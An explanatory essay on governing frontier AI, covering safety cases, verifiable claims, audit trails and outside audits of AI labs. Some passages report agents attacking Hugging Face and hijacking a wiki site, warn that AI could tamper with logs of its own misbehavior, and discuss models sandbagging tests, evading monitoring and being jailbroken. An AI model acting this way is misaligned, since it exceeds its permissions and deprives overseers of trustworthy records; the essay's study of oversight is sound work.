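Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

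Askell and colleagues' main answer is that companies can agree on safety and still compete. That is convincing for shared tests, but less so for a joint limit on speed, which restricts one of the main ways AI companies compete. Amodei's proposed law avoids part of the problem because a public authority would enforce the rules and small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. But the rules would still apply to newcomers just as they became serious competitors, when they had fewer staff than the leaders to do the paperwork. Exempting them at that point would undermine the arrangement, because the leaders would again have to worry about a careless rival.

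### Voluntary codes without penalties

Two older industries show how much enforcement can matter. The US chemical industry's voluntary program, Responsible Care, was meant to improve its members' conduct. King and Lenox, whose research Askell and colleagues cited, found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the program.

The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects power plants and shares the results within the industry. Askell and colleagues suggested that INPO may have been more successful because of its agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the program and impose meaningful penalties.

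The comparison supports a role for government, but it may make cooperation between AI companies look too easy. American power companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a careful company didn't risk losing its customers to a careless one. They also knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies may now have a similar worry. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

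Hassabis has proposed a body that would test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler reported that other AI leaders had endorsed the idea. Judging by these two industries, the body would probably need the power to punish companies, or the backing of a regulator that has it.

### Governments that refuse

Governments may not want to help. President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". Many people also fear that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it.

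ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might not shrink much and could even grow.

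For the same reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement later.

This is a good answer to the claim that the United States can do nothing without China. But it works best for delayed releases, which don't slow development itself because companies can keep improving their models in private. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow development, but ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead as a result. A government that cares most about staying ahead may therefore accept the delays and reject the limits.

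## What makes a claim about an AI system verifiable

By 2020, more than 80 organizations working on AI, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. Many agreed that safety, security, fairness and privacy were important. But the principles were not binding, and Brundage and colleagues pointed out that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company was following them. Critics accused companies of "ethics washing".

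Brundage and colleagues compared trust in AI developers with trust in air travel. People board a plane because they trust the technology, norms, laws and institutions behind it, not because the manufacturer runs a good publicity campaign about safety. These safeguards can also fail, as recent crashes had shown. Published principles are still useful because a company that publishes them has accepted a standard for others to judge it by, but others need evidence to tell whether the company meets that standard.

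### Claims that could turn out to be false

Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true, so a claim can be verifiable without being certain.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists examples of claims developers might make, some of which are much easier to disprove than others. A single unauthorized copy of the data could show that a developer had broken its promise to follow stated rules on data use. A promise to act broadly in society's interests is harder to disprove, because a company could claim to have kept it after doing almost anything.

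Precise numbers do little to make a claim verifiable if only the company can produce them. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on AI capabilities based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It also published its own models' results, but these came from its internal code, so outsiders couldn't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that such figures are also hard to compare between companies.

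Verification in this sense is much looser than formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a property, given certain assumptions. Engineers have used formal verification on safety-critical software for decades, but it requires a property they can state mathematically, such as that a program never divides by zero. It is much harder to state mathematically that a car always recognizes a pedestrian. When researchers applied a formal tool to YOLO, a common program for recognizing objects in images, they found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. Fixing those errors would make the program more reliable, but it wouldn't show that the model recognizes the right objects.

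A developer could also support every claim it makes and still be untrustworthy. Brundage and colleagues cited a well-known account in which trustworthiness consists of benevolence, integrity and ability. Evidence that a company keeps its promises is mostly evidence of integrity, and much weaker evidence that the promises were worth making.

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting claims to be verifiable. People whom AI may harm deserve a chance to examine what developers tell them. Once developers can support their claims, users and governments can expect more of developers. Competitors that can check on each other have less reason to cut corners, as Askell and colleagues had argued. Brundage and colleagues also worried that people without evidence would trust or reject AI blindly, and so use it where it is dangerous and avoid it where it would help.

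### Turning "our model is safe" into an argument

Brundage and colleagues turned to older industries for a way to organize the evidence. A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant may have to present an assurance case, a documented argument for a claim such as "this plant is safe". (An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case.) The regulator grants a certificate only if it finds the argument convincing.

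A common form of assurance case is Claims, Arguments and Evidence, or CAE. The main claim is a statement about the system that normally rests on sub-claims. The evidence can come from the system's design, its past record, tests or formal analysis. The arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. Any claim left unjustified is an assumption, and writing the case down makes assumptions easier to find.

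Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software, and advertises it as safe. That is too vague to test. A better claim would be that in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, the agent changes something outside the customer's project without permission and nobody stops it. The company could argue that the agent attempts this in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, and that its monitoring system stops at least nine in ten attempts. With invented numbers, the case might look like this:

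| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unauthorized change in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks | Several attempts in a new set of tests |
| Monitoring stops at least 90% of attempts | It stopped 930 of the 1,000 attempts that testers staged | A way to hide actions from the monitoring |
| The tests resemble customers' tasks | A comparison with a sample of real tasks | Customers who give the agent longer tasks or wider access |
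| The agent doesn't behave better because it recognizes a test | Similar behavior in tests and in ordinary use inside the company | Signs that the agent often knows it is in a test |
| Customers get the version that the company tested | A record of every change before release | An update after the tests |

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of tests. If the agent attempted an unauthorized change in one task in 1,000, it would still have a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without an attempt, so 300 clean tests would be weak evidence. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. The case also depends on an assumption missing from the table, that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones.

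A sceptic could weaken this argument without showing that the claim is false. If the agent turned out to recognize tests, for example, the company would lose much of its evidence, but the agent might still be as safe as the company said. To refute the claim, the sceptic would have to find many more failures than the claim predicts. If the claim were true, the agent would make about two unauthorized changes that nobody stopped in 20,000 customer tasks. If an auditor found ten in the company's records of those tasks, the claim would almost certainly be false.

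### Safety cases for advanced AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an agent that is safe in an isolated test environment may not be safe with access to a customer's passwords. Feakins and colleagues described the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as still at an early stage.

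In 2024, Anthropic sketched several safety cases for an imaginary model whose developers couldn't rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, do badly on tests on purpose, or undermine monitoring. Nuclear engineers don't have this problem, since a reactor can't try to mislead its inspectors. In a safety case for such a model, the developers have to explain why their evidence would be reliable even if the model were working against them.

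On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, safer. The guidelines cover training the model to act as intended, containing it and monitoring it. For instance, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do and track whether models recognize that they're being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability. The guidelines didn't apply to the use of models after training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought the full plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today",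 but he didn't know whether it would be enough.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use inside the company, and another before it could be released to customers. Groups within OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board may review or oversee the decisions. This is a much weaker check than in nuclear power, where an unconvinced regulator can refuse a certificate.

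In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research, one of the organizations OpenAI invited in to assess its models in November, will assess four of the claims. One is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which a single confirmed attempt would refute. Another is that strong tests don't provoke subversion. This is harder to settle, because a clean result might only mean that the tests weren't strong enough. A third is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. The first claim depends heavily on this one, since finding no attempts means little if OpenAI would have missed them.

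### Ten mechanisms in three groups

Brundage and colleagues used the word "mechanism" for any process, system or approach that provides evidence about behavior. They proposed ten mechanisms in three groups. Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and make their conduct more visible. Software mechanisms provide evidence about particular AI systems. Hardware mechanisms concern the computers, including who has enough computing power to check other people's claims.

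| Mechanism | Problem | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutions** | | | |
| Third-party audits | Outsiders can't see how a company develops its AI | Create a task force on how to conduct and fund audits | A coalition of developers and others, such as policymakers and civil society organizations |
| Red team exercises | Developers struggle to foresee risks that attackers might exploit | Run exercises, and share tools and good practices | AI developers |
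| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive to look for problems and no formal way to report them | Try out bounties | AI developers |
| Sharing of AI incidents | A company that reports its failures alone pays a price for it | Share more information, including through joint channels | AI developers |
| **Software** | | | |
| Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable records of their design, development and operation | Develop requirements for safety-critical uses | Standards bodies, with academia and industry |
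| Interpretability | It is hard to check claims about systems whose inner workings are obscure | Support research that helps with risk assessment and audits | AI developers and funding bodies |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Few developers have the skills, and there are no standards for comparing methods | Develop, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards | AI developers |
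| **Hardware** | | | |
| Secure hardware | Secure enclaves exist on ordinary chips but not on specialized AI chips | Develop security features for AI chips, or good practices for using secure hardware | Industry and academia |
| High-precision compute measurement | There is no standard way to measure how much computing power a project uses | Estimate one project's use in great detail, and report whether others could do the same | One or more AI labs |
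| Compute support for academia | Academics lack the computers to check claims about large systems | Substantially increase funding for computing power | Government funding bodies |

Nine of the ten recommendations involve industry, and five depend on AI developers alone. Most of them are modest steps, such as a task force, a trial or a detailed estimate for one project. Developers could therefore start without waiting for a new law, but their claims are the ones in doubt.

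Twelve of the 2020 report's contributors, including all five lead authors, returned to the subject in *Science* in December 2021. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that AI principles often leave a gap between the "what" and the "how", and that such gaps had allowed questionable behavior. Their subtitle lists incident sharing and auditing among the ways to help verify "the trustworthiness of actors". That is a more ambitious aim than verifying claims, which the 2020 report treated as only one part of trustworthiness.

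Several of the mechanisms depend on each other. Without an audit trail, auditors may have to take the company's word for what happened during training. Interpretability research could help them understand why a model behaves as it does, and some privacy techniques could let a company share a sensitive model with them more safely. Measurements of computing power might show auditors that the records are incomplete. If a company has much more computing power than its declared work required, they can ask what it did with the rest.

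Auditors can also examine the other mechanisms, for example by judging the quality of a company's red team exercises, which is why Brundage and colleagues called auditing a "meta-mechanism." Bounty hunters and academics can test systems too, but they may need a lot of computing power to test the largest ones thoroughly, and even an excellent auditor can't do much with poor records. A company that adopts only the most convenient mechanism may therefore get little from it.

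### Verification between countries

Brundage and colleagues considered arms control agreements between countries in an appendix. Verification can reassure each country that the others aren't cheating, but no higher authority will punish a violation, so the countries have to respond themselves by imposing sanctions, taking military action or building the weapon too.

They wrote that arms control is more likely to work if the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible than useful, countries can check compliance, and only a few countries need to agree. Countries have successfully limited land mines, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons, and have held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement. But early rules on submarines and poison gas failed in wartime, and Syria's government has used chemical weapons against civilians even though the ban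 on them is one of the most successful.

AI fits these conditions badly because it is widely available and has so many uses that the acceptable ones are hard to separate from the unacceptable ones. Brundage and colleagues thought that a broad ban on AI was unlikely to succeed, but that countries might agree to prohibit particular military uses. They focused mostly on lethal autonomous weapons, which countries have discussed at the United Nations since 2014. Supporters of a ban argue that a machine can't understand the moral context of killing, that such weapons would rarely be legal with the technology of the time, and that they could spread easily. Several great powers have replied that others will build them anyway.

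Hardware might make compliance easier to check. Inspectors can count and track computer chips, and a chip can perform only a known number of operations per second. Code, data and models are much harder to control because people can copy them easily. But the same chips could train a translation system or a system for choosing targets, so counting them wouldn't show whether a country had broken a ban on autonomous weapons. Brundage and colleagues described their ideas about hardware as exploratory and said it was unclear how such checks would work.

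### Objections to relying on verifiable claims

One objection is that developers choose which claims to make, so a company can invite outsiders to check its strongest claims and keep quiet about everything else. Reuters reported, for example, that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026 but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Checking the company's published claims would not have revealed the wiki episode.

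Brundage and colleagues partly answered this objection. They hoped that users, campaigners and policymakers would use the mechanisms to demand evidence for more specific claims. They also wrote that regulation would have to make developers provide evidence for important claims.

Brundage and colleagues agreed with critics that not every important claim can be checked. A narrow claim is easier to verify, but people usually care more about the broad one. For example, a company could show that its software agent rarely goes beyond a customer's project. That wouldn't show that the agent is good for society, or even that customers don't use it to write malicious software. Brundage and colleagues therefore offered their mechanisms for verifying claims as gradual improvements rather than a solution.

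A company's attitude to safety is particularly hard to turn into a narrow claim. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, argued that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Outsiders can still get some evidence about culture from employees. Brundage and colleagues wanted companies to keep staff well informed and give them safe ways to raise concerns.

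Verification could also make a harmful product look respectable. Suppose a company proves that its facial recognition system stores data securely and works equally well for people of every race. The police could still use the system to track peaceful protesters. Brundage and colleagues didn't address this objection directly, though they warned that misleading explanations of how a model works could create "unjustified trust", and that red teams which all use similar methods could give a false sense of security. Those warnings are about bad evidence, but the facial recognition company has good evidence for claims that don't address this harm. Their best answer is that regulators should limit some uses of AI, whatever the developer can prove about its system.

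A developer may face no consequences for a false claim. Customers often choose convenience over values such as privacy, so they may never ask for the evidence. The people most harmed by AI may prove that the claim is false but lack the power to change anything. Brundage and colleagues saw this as another reason regulation was necessary.

Regulators have started to require some of this evidence. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. In September, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom reported that the proposal left open how the limits would be enforced.

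## Independent audits and the records they need

AI developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as customers' data, but a company with something to hide can give the same reasons. Brundage and colleagues proposed third-party audits to address this problem. The auditor would see the private material under secure conditions and then report publicly whether the company's claims were accurate.

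Investors can't inspect a company's bank records, so they rely on the opinion of an accountant who has inspected them. An AI auditor might similarly examine how well a company protects privacy, how thoroughly it tested a system for safety, or where it got its data and labor. The auditor could compare the company's conduct with its own claims or with a separate standard.

### Who would do the auditing

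Brundage and colleagues described four forms that audits could take, without choosing between them:

| Who audits | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body with government power to police and punish | It can force a company to open its files | It needs a law and expert staff | Nuclear regulators |
| Government agencies | They don't depend on the company for money | Without legal powers, they depend on it for access | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models that companies volunteer |
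| Private experts | They can be highly skilled and quick to start | They depend on the company for access, and often for money | METR |
| The company's own staff, with some results made public | They can see nearly everything | The company employs them and chooses what to publish | Anthropic's risk reports |

A company's own auditors can also stop a product before it launches, which outsiders rarely can. Brundage and colleagues cited a design for such audits by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and others, in which the auditors collect documents at each stage of development, test the system, and weigh the results before the company decides whether to release it. The drawback is that the auditors and the engineers have the same employer. Raji and another group of researchers later compared outside audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment. They concluded that audits alone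 were unlikely to make AI developers accountable, because accountability depends heavily on the institutions around the auditors.

Audits also cost money, and Brundage and colleagues left open whether the audited companies, the biggest companies in the industry or taxpayers should pay. The licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark had proposed were one possible model.

Brundage and colleagues wanted governments and civil society to hold auditors to account, and hoped that auditors would value their reputations, as accountants do. They considered licensing auditors after a standard course of training, but doubted that one license could cover such a varied field. A license for a narrower skill, such as testing how systems handle inputs designed to fool them, might work better.

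*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended only a task force to study the options for auditing, because so much was unsettled. But it was explicit that private audits should add to government regulation, not replace it.

### What the records should contain

Auditors usually arrive after the important decisions have been made, so Brundage and colleagues wanted developers of safety-critical AI to keep an audit trail. This is a traceable log of how a system operates and, preferably, how its developers designed and tested it. The trail could start with the choice of problem to solve and continue through training to the investigation of any accident.

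One example in the research was the flight data recorder, which saves several kinds of data every second so that investigators can reconstruct what happened before a crash. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a log of every instruction the agent received, every command it ran and every reply it got.

A flight recorder shows what a machine did, but an auditor may also want to know whether the engineers had planned for it. Here the model was IEC 61508, a safety standard that many industries require, including nuclear power. Under standards like this one, engineers have to link each document to the next. Suppose a carmaker is developing an automatic brake:

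1. System requirement: the car must stop for a pedestrian when it is driving at up to 50 km/h.
2. Software requirement: the software must detect a pedestrian 40 meters away and signal the brakes within 0.2 seconds.
3. Design: one module finds pedestrians in the camera image, and another operates the brakes.
4. Tests: engineers test each module alone, then both together on the car's own computer.
5. Validation: engineers check the finished software against the software requirement.

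Every item has a number, and every document lists the numbers of the items it depends on. An auditor can trace a requirement to its test, or a test to the requirement it checks. If the carmaker later adds a requirement for braking at night and nobody writes a test for it, the auditor can easily see that the test is missing.

Machine learning breaks this chain at the design stage because no engineer writes the rule by which a neural network recognizes a pedestrian. Training the network on new data can also change its behavior even if the design stays the same, so an audit trail for AI has to cover the training data as well. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that developers could already log code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs, but had no standard for what to keep. A complete log is expensive to store, and a log that anyone can edit is of little use. The researchers wanted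 standards bodies, which often charge for their standards, to settle such questions and publish the answers for free.

Unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, an AI system might also tamper with the records of its own behavior. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. It advised developers to treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure. The 2020 report has little on this problem because it mostly concerns companies that might mislead an auditor.

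### One claim, from evidence to finding

Take the earlier claim that a company's software agent makes an unauthorized change that nobody stops in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks.

The auditor and the company first have to agree on what counts as permission, which versions of the agent the claim covers, and what period it covers. Then the auditor asks for the log of every task, the permissions each customer gave, the alarms the monitoring system raised, and the dates the company updated the agent.

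The auditor would next check whether the log is complete. They could ask customers for their own records of 60 tasks and look for each one in the company's log. If 5% of the entries were missing at random, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. But a dishonest company would delete only the failures. If it removed 20 entries out of 200,000, the auditor would have less than a 1% chance of catching it this way.

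A better defense is to make deletions visible. Software can compute a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code, so that changing or removing an entry alters all the later codes. If the company sends the auditor the latest code every day, it can't rewrite the log afterwards without the auditor being able to tell. It could still fail to record something, so the auditor also needs records from customers.

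Finally, the auditor has to look for failures. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 tasks with 95% confidence, the auditor would need to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no failures. At ten minutes per task, that would take 5,000 hours. If the auditor has time to examine only 3,000 tasks, finding no failures can't confirm the company's claim, though the claim might still be true.

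METR reached a finding of this kind in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI automating research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One piece of evidence was a survey about how people used the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticized the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

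METR later spent months on a deeper investigation inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes the results. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR had not expected this. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers have to take METR's word for those parts, as they would take an accountant's.

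### How much an auditor needs to see

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internal numbers and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access lets an auditor also see the code, training data, internal test results and other documents.

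White-box access helps because a model may have abilities or faults that ordinary questions don't reveal. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, an auditor with only black-box access can try a few thousand rewordings of the question. With white-box access, the auditor can also compute which changes to the wording are most likely to get around the refusal, or retrain the model briefly to see whether it can give the explanation at all. An auditor with the company's documents can find out which dangers its staff worried about and test for those first.

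Black-box access still has some advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also published in 2024, argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, partly because it is reliable. According to the paper, a black-box test gives direct evidence of how a system will behave in practice, works on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. So the two papers are compatible. A test of the model's answers is enough to catch a hiring system that prefers men, for example, but it can't show that a company trained the system on the data it said it did.

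Auditors need enough time to make use of their access to a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often got limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe kinds and levels of access.

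Miles Brundage and a new group of co-authors went further in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Brundage had by then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of AI companies but doesn't conduct them. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level is a time-limited examination of a particular system. At the highest level, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The auditors would look at the whole organization, since a safe model can become dangerous if the company has poor security.

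The levels would make it harder for companies to exaggerate how thoroughly outsiders have assessed their models. At present, two companies can both claim an outside assessment, even if one gave the assessors a week with a chatbot and the other gave them six months with its code. Current reviews are probably far below the top level. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

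### From short tests to a desk in the office

Outside testing began before any of these standards existed. METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access in the following months, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. OpenAI later signed voluntary agreements with the US and British government institutes, which it described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. By November 2025, the company was writing about outside assessments in much the same terms as the 2020 report. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said they could "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety.

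The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of voluntary tests. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. The fix may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and audits are supposed to prevent that.

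METR had more access in a pilot project in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). The report covers the danger from AI agents that the companies use themselves, a danger that tests before public release could miss or catch too late.

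After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days and ended up with six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, so auditors who need AI to read the logs also have to check the AI's work.

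In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, speak to employees, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later.

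The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organizations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Risks, incidents and company practices | Specific questions, such as misbehavior in one large training run |
| How long | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, data, records and monitoring systems |
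| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI withholds from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property |
| What they can publish | Their findings, subject to narrow redactions that they can challenge in public | Apollo can publish two reports, subject to redactions, but Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

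Reuters reported the Anthropic terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest of three levels of access Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report.

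OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

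Even when employees talk, Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo still has some useful protections. It can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable.

Employees may be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". Such fear would make interviews less informative, whoever is right about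 the dismissals.

thezvi considered the four OpenAI assessments worthwhile but noticed that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was close to the main purpose of an audit in the 2020 report. In December 2026, OpenAI's assessments were still at an early stage. Apollo's four months will run into 2027, and Transluce plans a second assessment of about eight weeks early that year, with broader access. Of the arrangements announced so far, only METR's at Anthropic comes close to employee-level access.

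### Audits by law and by accord

Lawmakers could make audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits every year from 2028. These would give outsiders a regular check that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but an annual audit could soon be out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's February report came out about three months after the report and already didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model the report covered.

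Two California bills from 2025 would address other parts of the problem. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state's attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models, and developers could use certification as a defense in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give companies a strong reason to seek an audit, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with the state and let the public report them for misconduct.

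The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (full clause in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company also agreed that an independent committee of its board would receive the auditor's reports.

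The accord is voluntary, and it establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories are to develop standards together. OpenAI has cited its November agreements as part of how it is keeping this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those agreements may well satisfy the accord, because it sets no minimum for what an auditor must see.

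### Certifying the paperwork

Under the accord's wording, a company could also pass an audit without being safe. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" doesn't assess whether what the company intended is adequate. For example, a monitoring system designed to catch half of the unauthorized actions by a company's agents would pass if it caught half, even though the other half went ahead.

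Audit trails have a similar weakness. In the automatic brake example, an auditor could confirm that every requirement has a test and that the software passed every test, even if nobody had thought to write a requirement about children running out from behind parked cars.

The best remedy is to let auditors run their own tests and decide what to look for. METR's agreement with OpenAI is better than the accord in this respect, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehavior, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed assessment is narrower. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behavior are good enough and cover enough, not only whether OpenAI ran them.

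Without agreed standards, auditors also have no settled way to decide how much evidence is enough. METR can say that a survey was too small, but another auditor might have accepted it. Avani Desai saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors, though she has an obvious commercial interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI assurance services (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Standards would make it easier to compare audits and recognize a bad one, but if standards bodies write them too early, companies may spend their effort on tests that newer models have made irrelevant.

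For now, auditors can help by stating exactly what they did. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Readers can give a finding less weight if they know the auditor had six days and no access to the code.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues hoped that concern for their reputations would keep auditors honest, but Arthur Andersen, one of the world's leading accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts for years before both companies collapsed.

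A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture raises this worry. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

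METR is closer to that second model. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to their models. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR therefore won't lose a fee if it criticizes Anthropic, but it could lose its access to the models, which Anthropic controls.

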